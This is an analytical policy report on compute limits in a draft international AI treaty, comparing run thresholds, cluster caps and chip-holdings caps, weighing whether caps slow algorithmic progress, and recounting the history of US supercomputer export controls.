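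One weakness of the cap is that it measures speed in 16-bit terms, so a cluster at the cap can perform more operations if its owner trains with shorter numbers. The cluster would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and two years in 8-bit arithmetic, which the draft assumes. With newer chips that support 4-bit arithmetic, a cluster with the same 16-bit speed would take one year, if developers learned to train well at that precision. The run threshold would still count all of those operations, but only if inspectors knew about the run.

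The cap also applies to each cluster separately. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of the maximum size. Legally, clusters that work together count as one, wherever they are. It is less certain that inspectors could detect this cooperation, because researchers are getting better at training one model across distant sites. *The Closing Window* lists several responses, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower cap, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, though it warns that a capable adversary could get around traffic monitoring.

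### What a cap on holdings would add

The draft has no limit on how many chips a state may own. The closest provision allows the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. This limit is meant to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty to build a superintelligence quickly.

Suppose a state may hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 50% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, they supply

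100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year

That is enough for one very large run or about 1,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Doing the work in 8-bit would double the available compute.

A cap of this size would not keep anyone from the capability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. The state could get there in under four months by using all its chips. Limiting the state to 10^24 FLOP a year would require a cap of 64 chips. No state that wanted to keep its existing AI services could accept that, so a holdings cap is a poor substitute for a run threshold.

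The chip cap does restrict the total number of runs, which the other limits leave open. With only a run threshold, a country with a million H100-equivalents could carry out more than 15,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP every year. It could train many variants and keep the best, or use some models to produce training data for others. The draft deals with part of this by requiring approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP. But 100,000 chips could perform about 156,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP in a year, and runs up to that size need no approval. A smaller stock of chips might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need compute for their experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

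A holdings cap would also give other states more time to respond if the treaty collapsed. A run threshold leaves all the chips in place, so a state that ignored it could start a huge run the next day. With a million H100-equivalents, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 days in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 117 days for a state that had kept to 100,000. Better methods would shorten the longer period, and after one year of 3x efficiency gains the state with 100,000 could get the same result in 39 days.

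The burden of a chip cap depends on who has to give up chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 is less than 1% of it. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly two million H100-equivalents each on average. A cap of 100,000 per firm would force them to give up about 95% of their chips.

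A cap on ownership would also miss some of the most important developers. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Drafters would have to decide whether rented chips count towards the owner's total or the user's. If rented chips count only towards the owner's, a developer could rent from several owners and use far more than any one of them may hold. Counting all chips in a state's territory would avoid this problem at home, but the state's companies could still rent chips abroad.

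A holdings cap is easier to verify than a run threshold in one respect, because inspectors can find and count chips without seeing what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start such inspections immediately if they allowed one another access. But they think it is hard to prove that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Inspectors might have to repeat some of the declared work to check it, which requires computers that both sides trust.

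Small counting errors also do less damage under a chip cap. If inspectors missed 1,000 chips, a state at a cap of 100,000 would be only 1% over. Under the draft's run threshold, the same mistake would be serious, because 1,000 unmonitored H100s could finish an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days of 8-bit training.

### Better methods, faster chips and longer runs

Better methods weaken all of these limits at the same rate. Let C be the permitted speed of a cluster, H the permitted speed of a state's whole stock, u the utilisation and d the length of a run. In terms of what today's methods can do, the limits after t years are equivalent to

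- run threshold: T × g^t
- cluster cap: C × u × d × g^t
- holdings cap, for one year's work: H × u × (one year) × g^t

The factor g^t is the same in every line, so efficiency gains alone give negotiators no reason to prefer one kind of limit over another. They would have to cut any of them by a factor of g every year to keep the permitted capability constant. The limits differ in how they respond to other changes.

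| Limit | Better methods | Faster chips | Longer runs | Is total work limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run threshold | Weaken it by g a year | No effect | No effect | No |
| Cluster cap in H100-equivalents | Weaken it by g a year | No effect | Allow larger runs | No |
| Cluster cap in number of chips | Weaken it by g a year | Weaken it further | Allow larger runs | No |
| Holdings cap in H100-equivalents | Weaken it by g a year | No effect | Allow larger runs, but leave less for other work | Yes |
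| Holdings cap in number of chips | Weaken it by g a year | Weaken it further | Allow larger runs, but leave less for other work | Yes, but the total grows with chip speed |

The choice of unit matters because one recent chip can count as several H100s. The draft converts a chip into H100-equivalents by multiplying its speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, by the length of the numbers in bits, then dividing by 15,840, the product for an H100. Sun (2025) lists Nvidia's B200 at 10 quadrillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 at 15 quadrillion and the newer Rubin at 35 quadrillion for training. A B200 is therefore about 2.5 H100-equivalents, a B300 about 3.8 and a Rubin about 8.8. The gain could be smaller for developers who train with numbers longer than 4 bits.

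A state with a cap of 100,000 chips could replace its H100s with Rubins and have the equivalent of 880,000 H100s without breaking the rule. Its annual capacity would grow from 1.6 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The two chips are about four years apart, so chip speed grew by roughly 1.7x a year. If methods also improved by 3x a year, a chip cap would weaken by about 5x a year. A limit with a 500-fold margin would then last 3.8 years, compared with 5.7 if chip speed stayed fixed. If methods improved by 16x a year, faster chips would shorten the limit's life only from 2.2 to 1.9 years.

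By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the B300 brought in the majority, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A cap on the number of chips that treated the H100 as typical would be out of date today, even if training methods had not changed.

Any cap on holdings would still stop the growth that comes from buying more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. If the world's stock triples in a year and methods also become three times as efficient, the amount of work the world can do, measured by today's methods, grows ninefold. Under a fixed cap in H100-equivalents, it would still grow, but only threefold.

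### Where lowering has to stop

*The Closing Window*, whose author Peter Barnett also worked on the draft treaty, describes two problems that follow from more efficient training. First, a dangerous model may eventually need less compute than the run threshold allows on monitored clusters, so governments must lower the threshold. Second, small, unmonitored clusters eventually become enough to train such a model, however low the threshold is. The paper argues that a threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and everything developers can train below the threshold is safe.

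Lowering the run threshold is the easier task because inspectors are already at the monitored sites, but each cut requires them to check the work there more closely. In 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, so to rule out an illegal run, inspectors would have to account for all but 2.8 hours of the cluster's time. After two yearly cuts of 3x, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the permitted gap would be 19 minutes. Scher and Thiergart already think it is hard to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation.

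Unmonitored clusters limit how far the coalition can usefully lower the run threshold. Sixteen H100s can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year without an inspector seeing them. If the coalition lowered the threshold below that level without also lowering the cluster cap, a violator could complete a banned run undetected in under a year. That level is half of the draft's starting threshold. If the coalition cut the threshold by 3x a year to match algorithmic progress, it would reach that level in less than eight months, and from then on it would have to lower the cluster cap too.

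The cluster cap could be cut for only a few years before it fell below a single chip. At 3x a year, the cap of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two, and would drop below one H100 after about two and a half years. It would reach one H100 in about a year and a half at 6x a year, one year at 16x and eight months at 60x. Two of the newer Rubin chips already exceed the cap, and after about six months of cuts at 3x a year, one Rubin would as well.

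Finding the chips becomes a problem before that. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the draft's thresholds and set out a schedule for finding the clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for locating such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
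| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Large sites are easy to find with satellites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues would rely mostly on sales records, compulsory reporting, informants and undercover operations. They say such clusters may be quite difficult to find, and that they chose 16 partly because a lower cap would be even harder to enforce. MIRI says clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

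The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text. The draft gives states 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the cap, but the schedule allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A hidden cluster of just under 100 H100s needs about four months to perform 10^24 FLOP, so it could complete six such runs if it stayed hidden for the full two years. A lower cap would add many more small clusters to the search. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step, which would offset less than eight months of progress at 3x a year.

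A very low limit would also restrict ordinary users. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared several kinds of harmful campaign that use small AI models with ordinary academic and business workloads, and found that every ordinary workload needed more compute than any of the campaigns. The compute for a single biomedical research experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content, so a limit low enough to stop that would also stop the research. The comparison covers fraud and propaganda with small models, not the training of superintelligence, so it doesn't show that MIRI's numbers are too low. It does suggest that regulators can't use compute limits against every harm, because some harms would require a limit too low for legitimate work.

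Lower limits would not keep a dangerous model from being run once it exists. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, as *The Closing Window* notes, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would probably be enough to run it. A holdings cap would only limit how many copies a state could run.

The possible cuts would therefore offset only a few years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, and much less if methods improve at the faster rates. MIRI's team also proposes restricting research, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the falling compute requirement as the reason. *The Closing Window* estimates that governments would probably need some such restriction to restrain AI for more than a few months.

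## Whether limits on compute slow algorithmic progress

The calculations so far assume that methods improve at the same rate under any limit. But researchers need compute to find better methods, so a limit could slow the progress that weakens it. A run threshold doesn't restrict small experiments, while a holdings cap makes them compete for chips with large training runs and customer use. If progress depends on the number of experiments, a holdings cap should therefore weaken more slowly than a run threshold.

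### What 36 innovations cost

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, in which Peter Barnett of MIRI asks how many of the methods behind recent models researchers could have developed under a compute cap. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from earlier versions. He chose these models because they were the strongest open ones when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail.

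For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of every model trained for the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could now do that much work in a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once, and one method for spreading a model across a cluster took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

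Barnett then tested a cap on a researcher's total FLOP and a cap on hardware speed. A FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of 8 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

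MIRI's draft treaty would have been even less of an obstacle. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments, so its ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped none of the 36. Twenty-four of them took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, so their developers would not have needed an inspector's approval.

However, algorithmic innovations are taking more compute to develop. Among innovations that took a measurable amount, the FLOP used grew 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1x a year. The compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

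A run threshold of 10^24 FLOP would still allow such a project if the developers split the work into several runs. It is also unclear how much of the growth was necessary. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more FLOP, and some might have managed with less.

### What the published costs leave out

Barnett's totals cover only published experiments on ideas that worked. They omit failed ideas, early trials, and later tests of whether a method holds up in larger models. They also omit secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything developers do after pre-training. Someone working under a cap would not know in advance which 36 ideas to pursue, and would have to spend compute on the failures too.

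Failed attempts could use far more compute than successful ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and other training. Epoch AI researchers found similar shares at Chinese companies.

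Missing data also weakens the result for 8 H100s. The study's table gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the 13 without one include 10 of the 12 that took more than 10^22 FLOP. One of those ten is multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek method that reduces the memory a model needs. Its experiments took 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 8 H100s about 15 months in 16-bit arithmetic. With complete data, the hardware cap would probably have ruled out more than half of the innovations.

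The study may also overstate what a cap would prevent. Researchers with less compute could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or leave their chips running for longer. The study counts every innovation equally, however much compute it saves. But the transformer, which saved more compute than any other innovation of the period, was among those that took the least compute to develop.

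### Whether researchers can replace compute

Economists approach the question by asking whether more researchers can make up for less compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write progress in algorithmic efficiency A as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is research compute and L is research labour. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as methods improve, θ is a constant, and λ allows for waste when many people work in parallel. The function F combines compute and labour into research effort:

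F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When compute is fixed, extra labour can keep raising research effort if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1. With equal weights, ten times as much labour on the same chips raises research effort 4.6x if σ = 2.58 and not at all if σ = 0.

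Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. The easier it is to replace staff with chips, the further a company that minimises its costs will shift towards compute in response. The 27 yearly observations gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

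They then tried a second version, because experiments may have to be nearly as large as a company's biggest models to be informative. The input here is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs, a rough count of near-frontier experiments. The estimate fell to σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

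Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data can't show which is. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 90% for everything other than final training runs. A constant error would not change σ, but a share that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong. Because the assumption makes research compute a fixed fraction of training compute, the second version, which controls for training compute, can estimate substitution only from changes in headcount.

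The first version is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell them apart. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

If the second version is right, a run threshold would make experiments more plentiful. The threshold stops training runs from growing, so a company that keeps buying chips can run more and more experiments at the largest legal size. Under a holdings cap, the company could get more experiments only by shrinking its biggest runs or serving fewer customers.

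A third model makes compute the only input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the compute for experiments grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of efficiency. They accept that the assumption is contestable, and adopted it partly because it keeps the model simple.

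The model can be used to estimate how a freeze on chips would affect efficiency. In this example, λ and β are both 1, and experimental compute and efficiency have each been growing 3x a year, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assume. If a holdings cap then keeps experimental compute constant, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. It reaches 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three, compared with 3, 9 and 27 times without the cap. The yearly growth factor falls from 3x to 2.1x, then 1.5x, then 1.3x. A tenfold margin would therefore last about eight years instead of two.

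A cap that took chips away would slow algorithmic progress much more. If the largest owners had to give up about 95% of their chips, as under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and their experiments shrank in proportion, algorithmic efficiency in this model would rise by only about 5% in the first year.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version that includes researchers. If compute and labour count equally and labour keeps tripling every year while compute stays fixed, the long-run factor is the square root of three, or about 1.7x. Barnett's catalogue makes the steepest slowdowns look unlikely, since many important methods took very little compute. But he measures the compute used for each successful method, while these models are meant to cover the whole search, and no published data connect the two.

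### Methods that pay off only in large runs

A run threshold could also slow progress by keeping developers from making their runs larger. Much of the measured gain before 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with run size, so these developers should gain less. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the difference using the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, pre-training became about 21,400 times more efficient with the actual growth in run size, but only 155 times more efficient for a run fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At the fixed size, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, a gain of 1.9x a year instead of 3.3x.

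Even the slower figure comes mostly from the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same experiments as showing efficiency gains of 1.5x a year for small runs and 2.5x a year at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues find that gains at 10^16 FLOP might total only 20x over a decade, less than the 32x from Moore's law. They think that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because a method that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in small experiments.

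Forethought concludes that if most gains need larger runs, the cap on run size in MIRI's draft treaty will last longer than the usual estimate of 3x efficiency gains a year implies, and there is less reason for the treaty to ban research into better methods. Forethought also doubts proposals that would slow research while letting runs keep growing, such as *AI 2040*, which would let the largest runs rise from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. At that size, the advantages of new methods would be so large that researchers could hardly miss them.

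There are two problems with relying on this evidence. First, it covers pre-training, and Forethought found no conclusive study of whether reasoning training also works better at scale, though it thinks this likely. Second, useful methods can show their value before they are scaled up. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculate from the original transformer paper that the transformer already needed 20 to 50 times less compute than rival translation models. They also trained small language models and found that methods such as a newer way of encoding word positions together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5x, while methods suited to large models made the small ones worse.

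The pattern may also reflect what researchers were trying to do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on methods A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) × T

Better methods stop helping once A exceeds T, so a fixed limit on T would eventually stop all progress. But developers looked for methods that suit ever larger runs because they expected to have them. A lasting cap would give them a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, and the past rate of progress for small runs might understate what they could find.

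### DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity spurs efficiency

Some people go further and argue that a shortage of chips makes researchers more inventive. Their usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. Meta used 30.8 million hours on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that hardware controls can't stop a country from building models near the frontier. They quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

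Scarcity alone can't explain the elevenfold difference. DeepSeek-V3 came out later than the Llama model and uses a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Developers had already used this design in language models for years. Some people also doubt the figures DeepSeek reported.

Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett's catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and he thinks this overstates the company's share, because developers tend to cite their own work. Four of those five took between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP each, which puts them among the catalogue's 12 most compute-intensive innovations. The innovation that used the most compute in the whole catalogue, a way of training models to predict several pieces of text at once, came from researchers at Meta, and DeepSeek adapted it about eight months later.

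DeepSeek was also short of chips only compared with its American competitors. Its final training run alone used the equivalent of about 1,900 chips running for two months. Its record therefore supports the narrower claim that a developer with far fewer chips than the leaders can build on published methods, add some of its own, and match an open model from a richer company. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have found with more chips. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict caps would steer researchers towards methods that need less compute, but his data come from a period when compute was relatively abundant, so they can't be used to test this.

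### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could raise the rate of progress under either limit, because they add research labour without adding people. An early example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found changes which cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would make progress speed up by itself, with human labour and training compute held constant. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help find better methods. This loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

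(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the Rosetta Stone paper. They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 0.15. That means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

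Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, so the true average was probably lower, but they also think the return is rising. The calculation is rough and doesn't account for the finding that some methods work only at scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* can't fill this gap, because its model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute.

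AI help would weaken the effect of a holdings cap even if each point on the index added only 9% to research effort. In the earlier example, with chips frozen and no growth in staff, the yearly factor fell to 1.3x by the third year. With the 9% gain, it would be 2.5x in the first year, 1.9x in the second and 1.7x in the third. With a 15% gain, it would stay at about 3x, and with a larger gain it would rise.

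The type of limit matters because AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A run threshold doesn't count that use, so companies could expand it freely. Under a holdings cap, chips that are running AI researchers can't be used for experiments, although better methods would let the same chips run more copies.

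It is uncertain how much those copies would achieve. The research organisation METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human experts' gains diminished much more slowly. This was one task, but it suggests that a company can't yet make up for a shortage of experiments by running more agents.

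### The yearly factor under each limit

The table assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year before any limit takes effect. The run threshold lets the stock of chips keep growing, while the holdings cap freezes it at its present size.

| View of progress | Run threshold | Holdings cap |
|---|---|---|
| Most methods are cheap to develop (Barnett) | About 3x | About 3x |
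| Experiments are the only input (Whitfill and colleagues) | About 3x | 2.1x in the first year, 1.3x in the third |
| Labour replaces compute easily (Whitfill and Wu, first version) | About 3x | 2.3x to 2.5x in the first three years, if labour triples every year |
| Most gains need larger runs (Forethought) | At most about 1.9x | Near 3x until the largest runs stop growing, then at most about 1.9x |
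| AI systems help at the 9% rate (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3x or more | 2.5x in the first year, 1.7x in the third |

The best-supported reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow under a run threshold is that some methods work only at scale, a claim that rests on controlled experiments. If this effect halves the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, as Forethought's figures roughly suggest, a yearly gain of 10x would become about 3x, and the limit would protect for twice as long. But the experiments cover only pre-training, and the 10x estimate also includes gains from reasoning training and better data, which may not slow as much. It would be safer to set a run threshold on the assumption that progress will continue at its present rate, and to treat any slowdown as extra time.

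A holdings cap has a better chance of slowing research, because it limits both the number of experiments and how many AIs can work as researchers. The size of the effect depends on σ, which can't be estimated precisely from current data. A cap near today's stock might barely slow progress if people and software can replace chips. A much lower cap would probably slow it more, but Barnett's results suggest that researchers could still find many useful methods even under a very tight cap.

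## Export limits on supercomputers: a fixed performance line that kept being raised

Governments have set numerical limits on computing for decades. In 1984 the United States and Japan began jointly restricting exports of the fastest computers, mainly to keep other states from using them to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes or track submarines. Computers improved so quickly that the American limit in 2002 was almost a thousand times the limit the two governments had set in 1991.

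### The line and its units

Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed government approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, describes how personal computers ended this requirement. Manufacturers around the world were selling them by the million, and officials had no practical way to track them. The Commerce Department freed the first models for export in January 1985 and concentrated its controls on the fastest machines. At first it worked with Japan from a list of about ten computers and added new ones that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s.

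In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a number, 195 MTOPS. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, is the unit of a measure called *composite theoretical performance*. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s. The formula for the measure combines the speed of a computer's processing elements with the length of the numbers they handle and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moves inside the machine. Officials could calculate a computer's rating from its hardware, without running any software.

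In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the rules. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and military buyers there faced a lower performance limit than civilian ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002) give the later limits.

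| Date | Line | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million FLOP/s | New computers under the US–Japan arrangement |
| December 1988 (proposed) | 160 million FLOP/s | First published US definition of a supercomputer |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | Licences for tier 3 |
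| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) | Licences for tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Licences for tier 3, all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Licences for tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Licences for tier 3 |

The rows before 1996 are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because the early definition mainly determined which exports needed strict safeguards, such as 24-hour surveillance of the machine. Within tier 3, the civilian performance line rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7x a year, with most of the increase in the last two years.

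The unit of measurement also became outdated. By 2000, government experts and computer makers were telling GAO that MTOPS depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Actual performance differed from the MTOPS figure by up to a factor of two. In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US law.

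The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of FLOP/s. The legal wording, reproduced in Law Insider's *adjusted peak performance definition*, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suits weapons simulations, but AI developers mostly train with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so the formula would rate their chips on a capability they hardly use. Wassenaar members agreed to raise the line again in December 2009, and the White House reported the change to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

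### Why ordinary computers overtook it

By 1993, export law treated makers of desktop workstations as supercomputer companies. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that year, an employee asked him to raise the performance line because the company's workstations now exceeded it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. Makers then began to put many processors in one workstation, and such machines became about a hundred times faster between 1992 and 1995.

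Goodman and colleagues argued that a performance line makes sense only if some important military uses need very fast computers, some hostile country has the skills to pursue those uses, and governments can control who gets the computers. They used these conditions to derive a workable range for the line.

The lower bound of the range is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't control or that countries of concern already have. A limit set below it burdens exporters without stopping anybody. The upper bound is the smallest amount of computing power needed for any sensitive use that requires more than the lower bound. A limit set above it lets buyers have the computers for that use.

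Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Some sensitive uses clustered at about 7,000, including the design of acoustic sensors and the processing of certain radar images. Another group, including military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear explosions, started at about 10,000. A line between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have protected nearly everything that export controls could still protect. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put both groups out of reach of the controls.

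Many uses were already beyond the reach of export controls. A large share of military research and design work needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, as did the basic work of designing a nuclear weapon that would explode. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past".

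The upper bound was harder to estimate because it depended on asking scientists and engineers for the least powerful computer that would do their job, and most were used to asking for more power. The 1995 team had about three months and could interview people about only a small fraction of some 700 defence applications.

### Testing whether a computer could be controlled

Goodman and colleagues judged controllability by six features of a computer:

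- **Size.** Small machines are easy to move and need no special building.
- **Age.** Owners resell old machines. One manufacturer reported that customers removed half of its systems within four years.
- **Room to expand.** A buyer can start with a machine below the line and add processors until it exceeds the line.
- **Number sold.** A maker can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies put the limit anywhere from about 200 to several thousand.
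- **Dealers.** A maker that sells through resellers may not know who the final buyers are.
- **Entry price.** Many universities and company departments can afford a system that starts below about $500,000.

The fastest computers to fail this test in 1995 included the Silicon Graphics Challenge series. The company had sold several thousand, many through resellers. A two-processor version of one model cost $128,000, and the full 18-processor version cost $1.2 million. An owner could upgrade from one to the other without the maker's help, so the maker might know where a machine was but not how fast it was. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale.

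GAO thought the evidence for this was weak. The study gave only vague cut-offs for its six features and never estimated the cost of controlling the machines. In a companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American firms dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was too narrow a test in a global market. GAO also asked government agencies for cases of buyers illegally upgrading exported computers, and the agencies provided none.

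Clusters were better evidence that the line had stopped working. By early 2000, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had confirmed that people had linked ordinary computers into systems of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The government raised the line that August, but only to 28,000 MTOPS. The export rules covered individual machines, so anyone could lawfully buy the parts for a much faster system. Scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that engineers in China and India knew how to build clusters, although running them was harder than building them. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this loophole by counting linked chips as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

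### How the government revised the line

Goodman and colleagues found that officials tended to postpone reviews until complaints from manufacturers built up, and recommended a review at least once a year. Clinton had decided in 1993 that the government should review the controls periodically, and by 2000 the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the National Security Council were taking part. The President announced the new level and the Commerce Department issued the rule. Other governments also influenced the limit. In 1993 American officials wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS, but agreed on 1,500 in talks with Japan.

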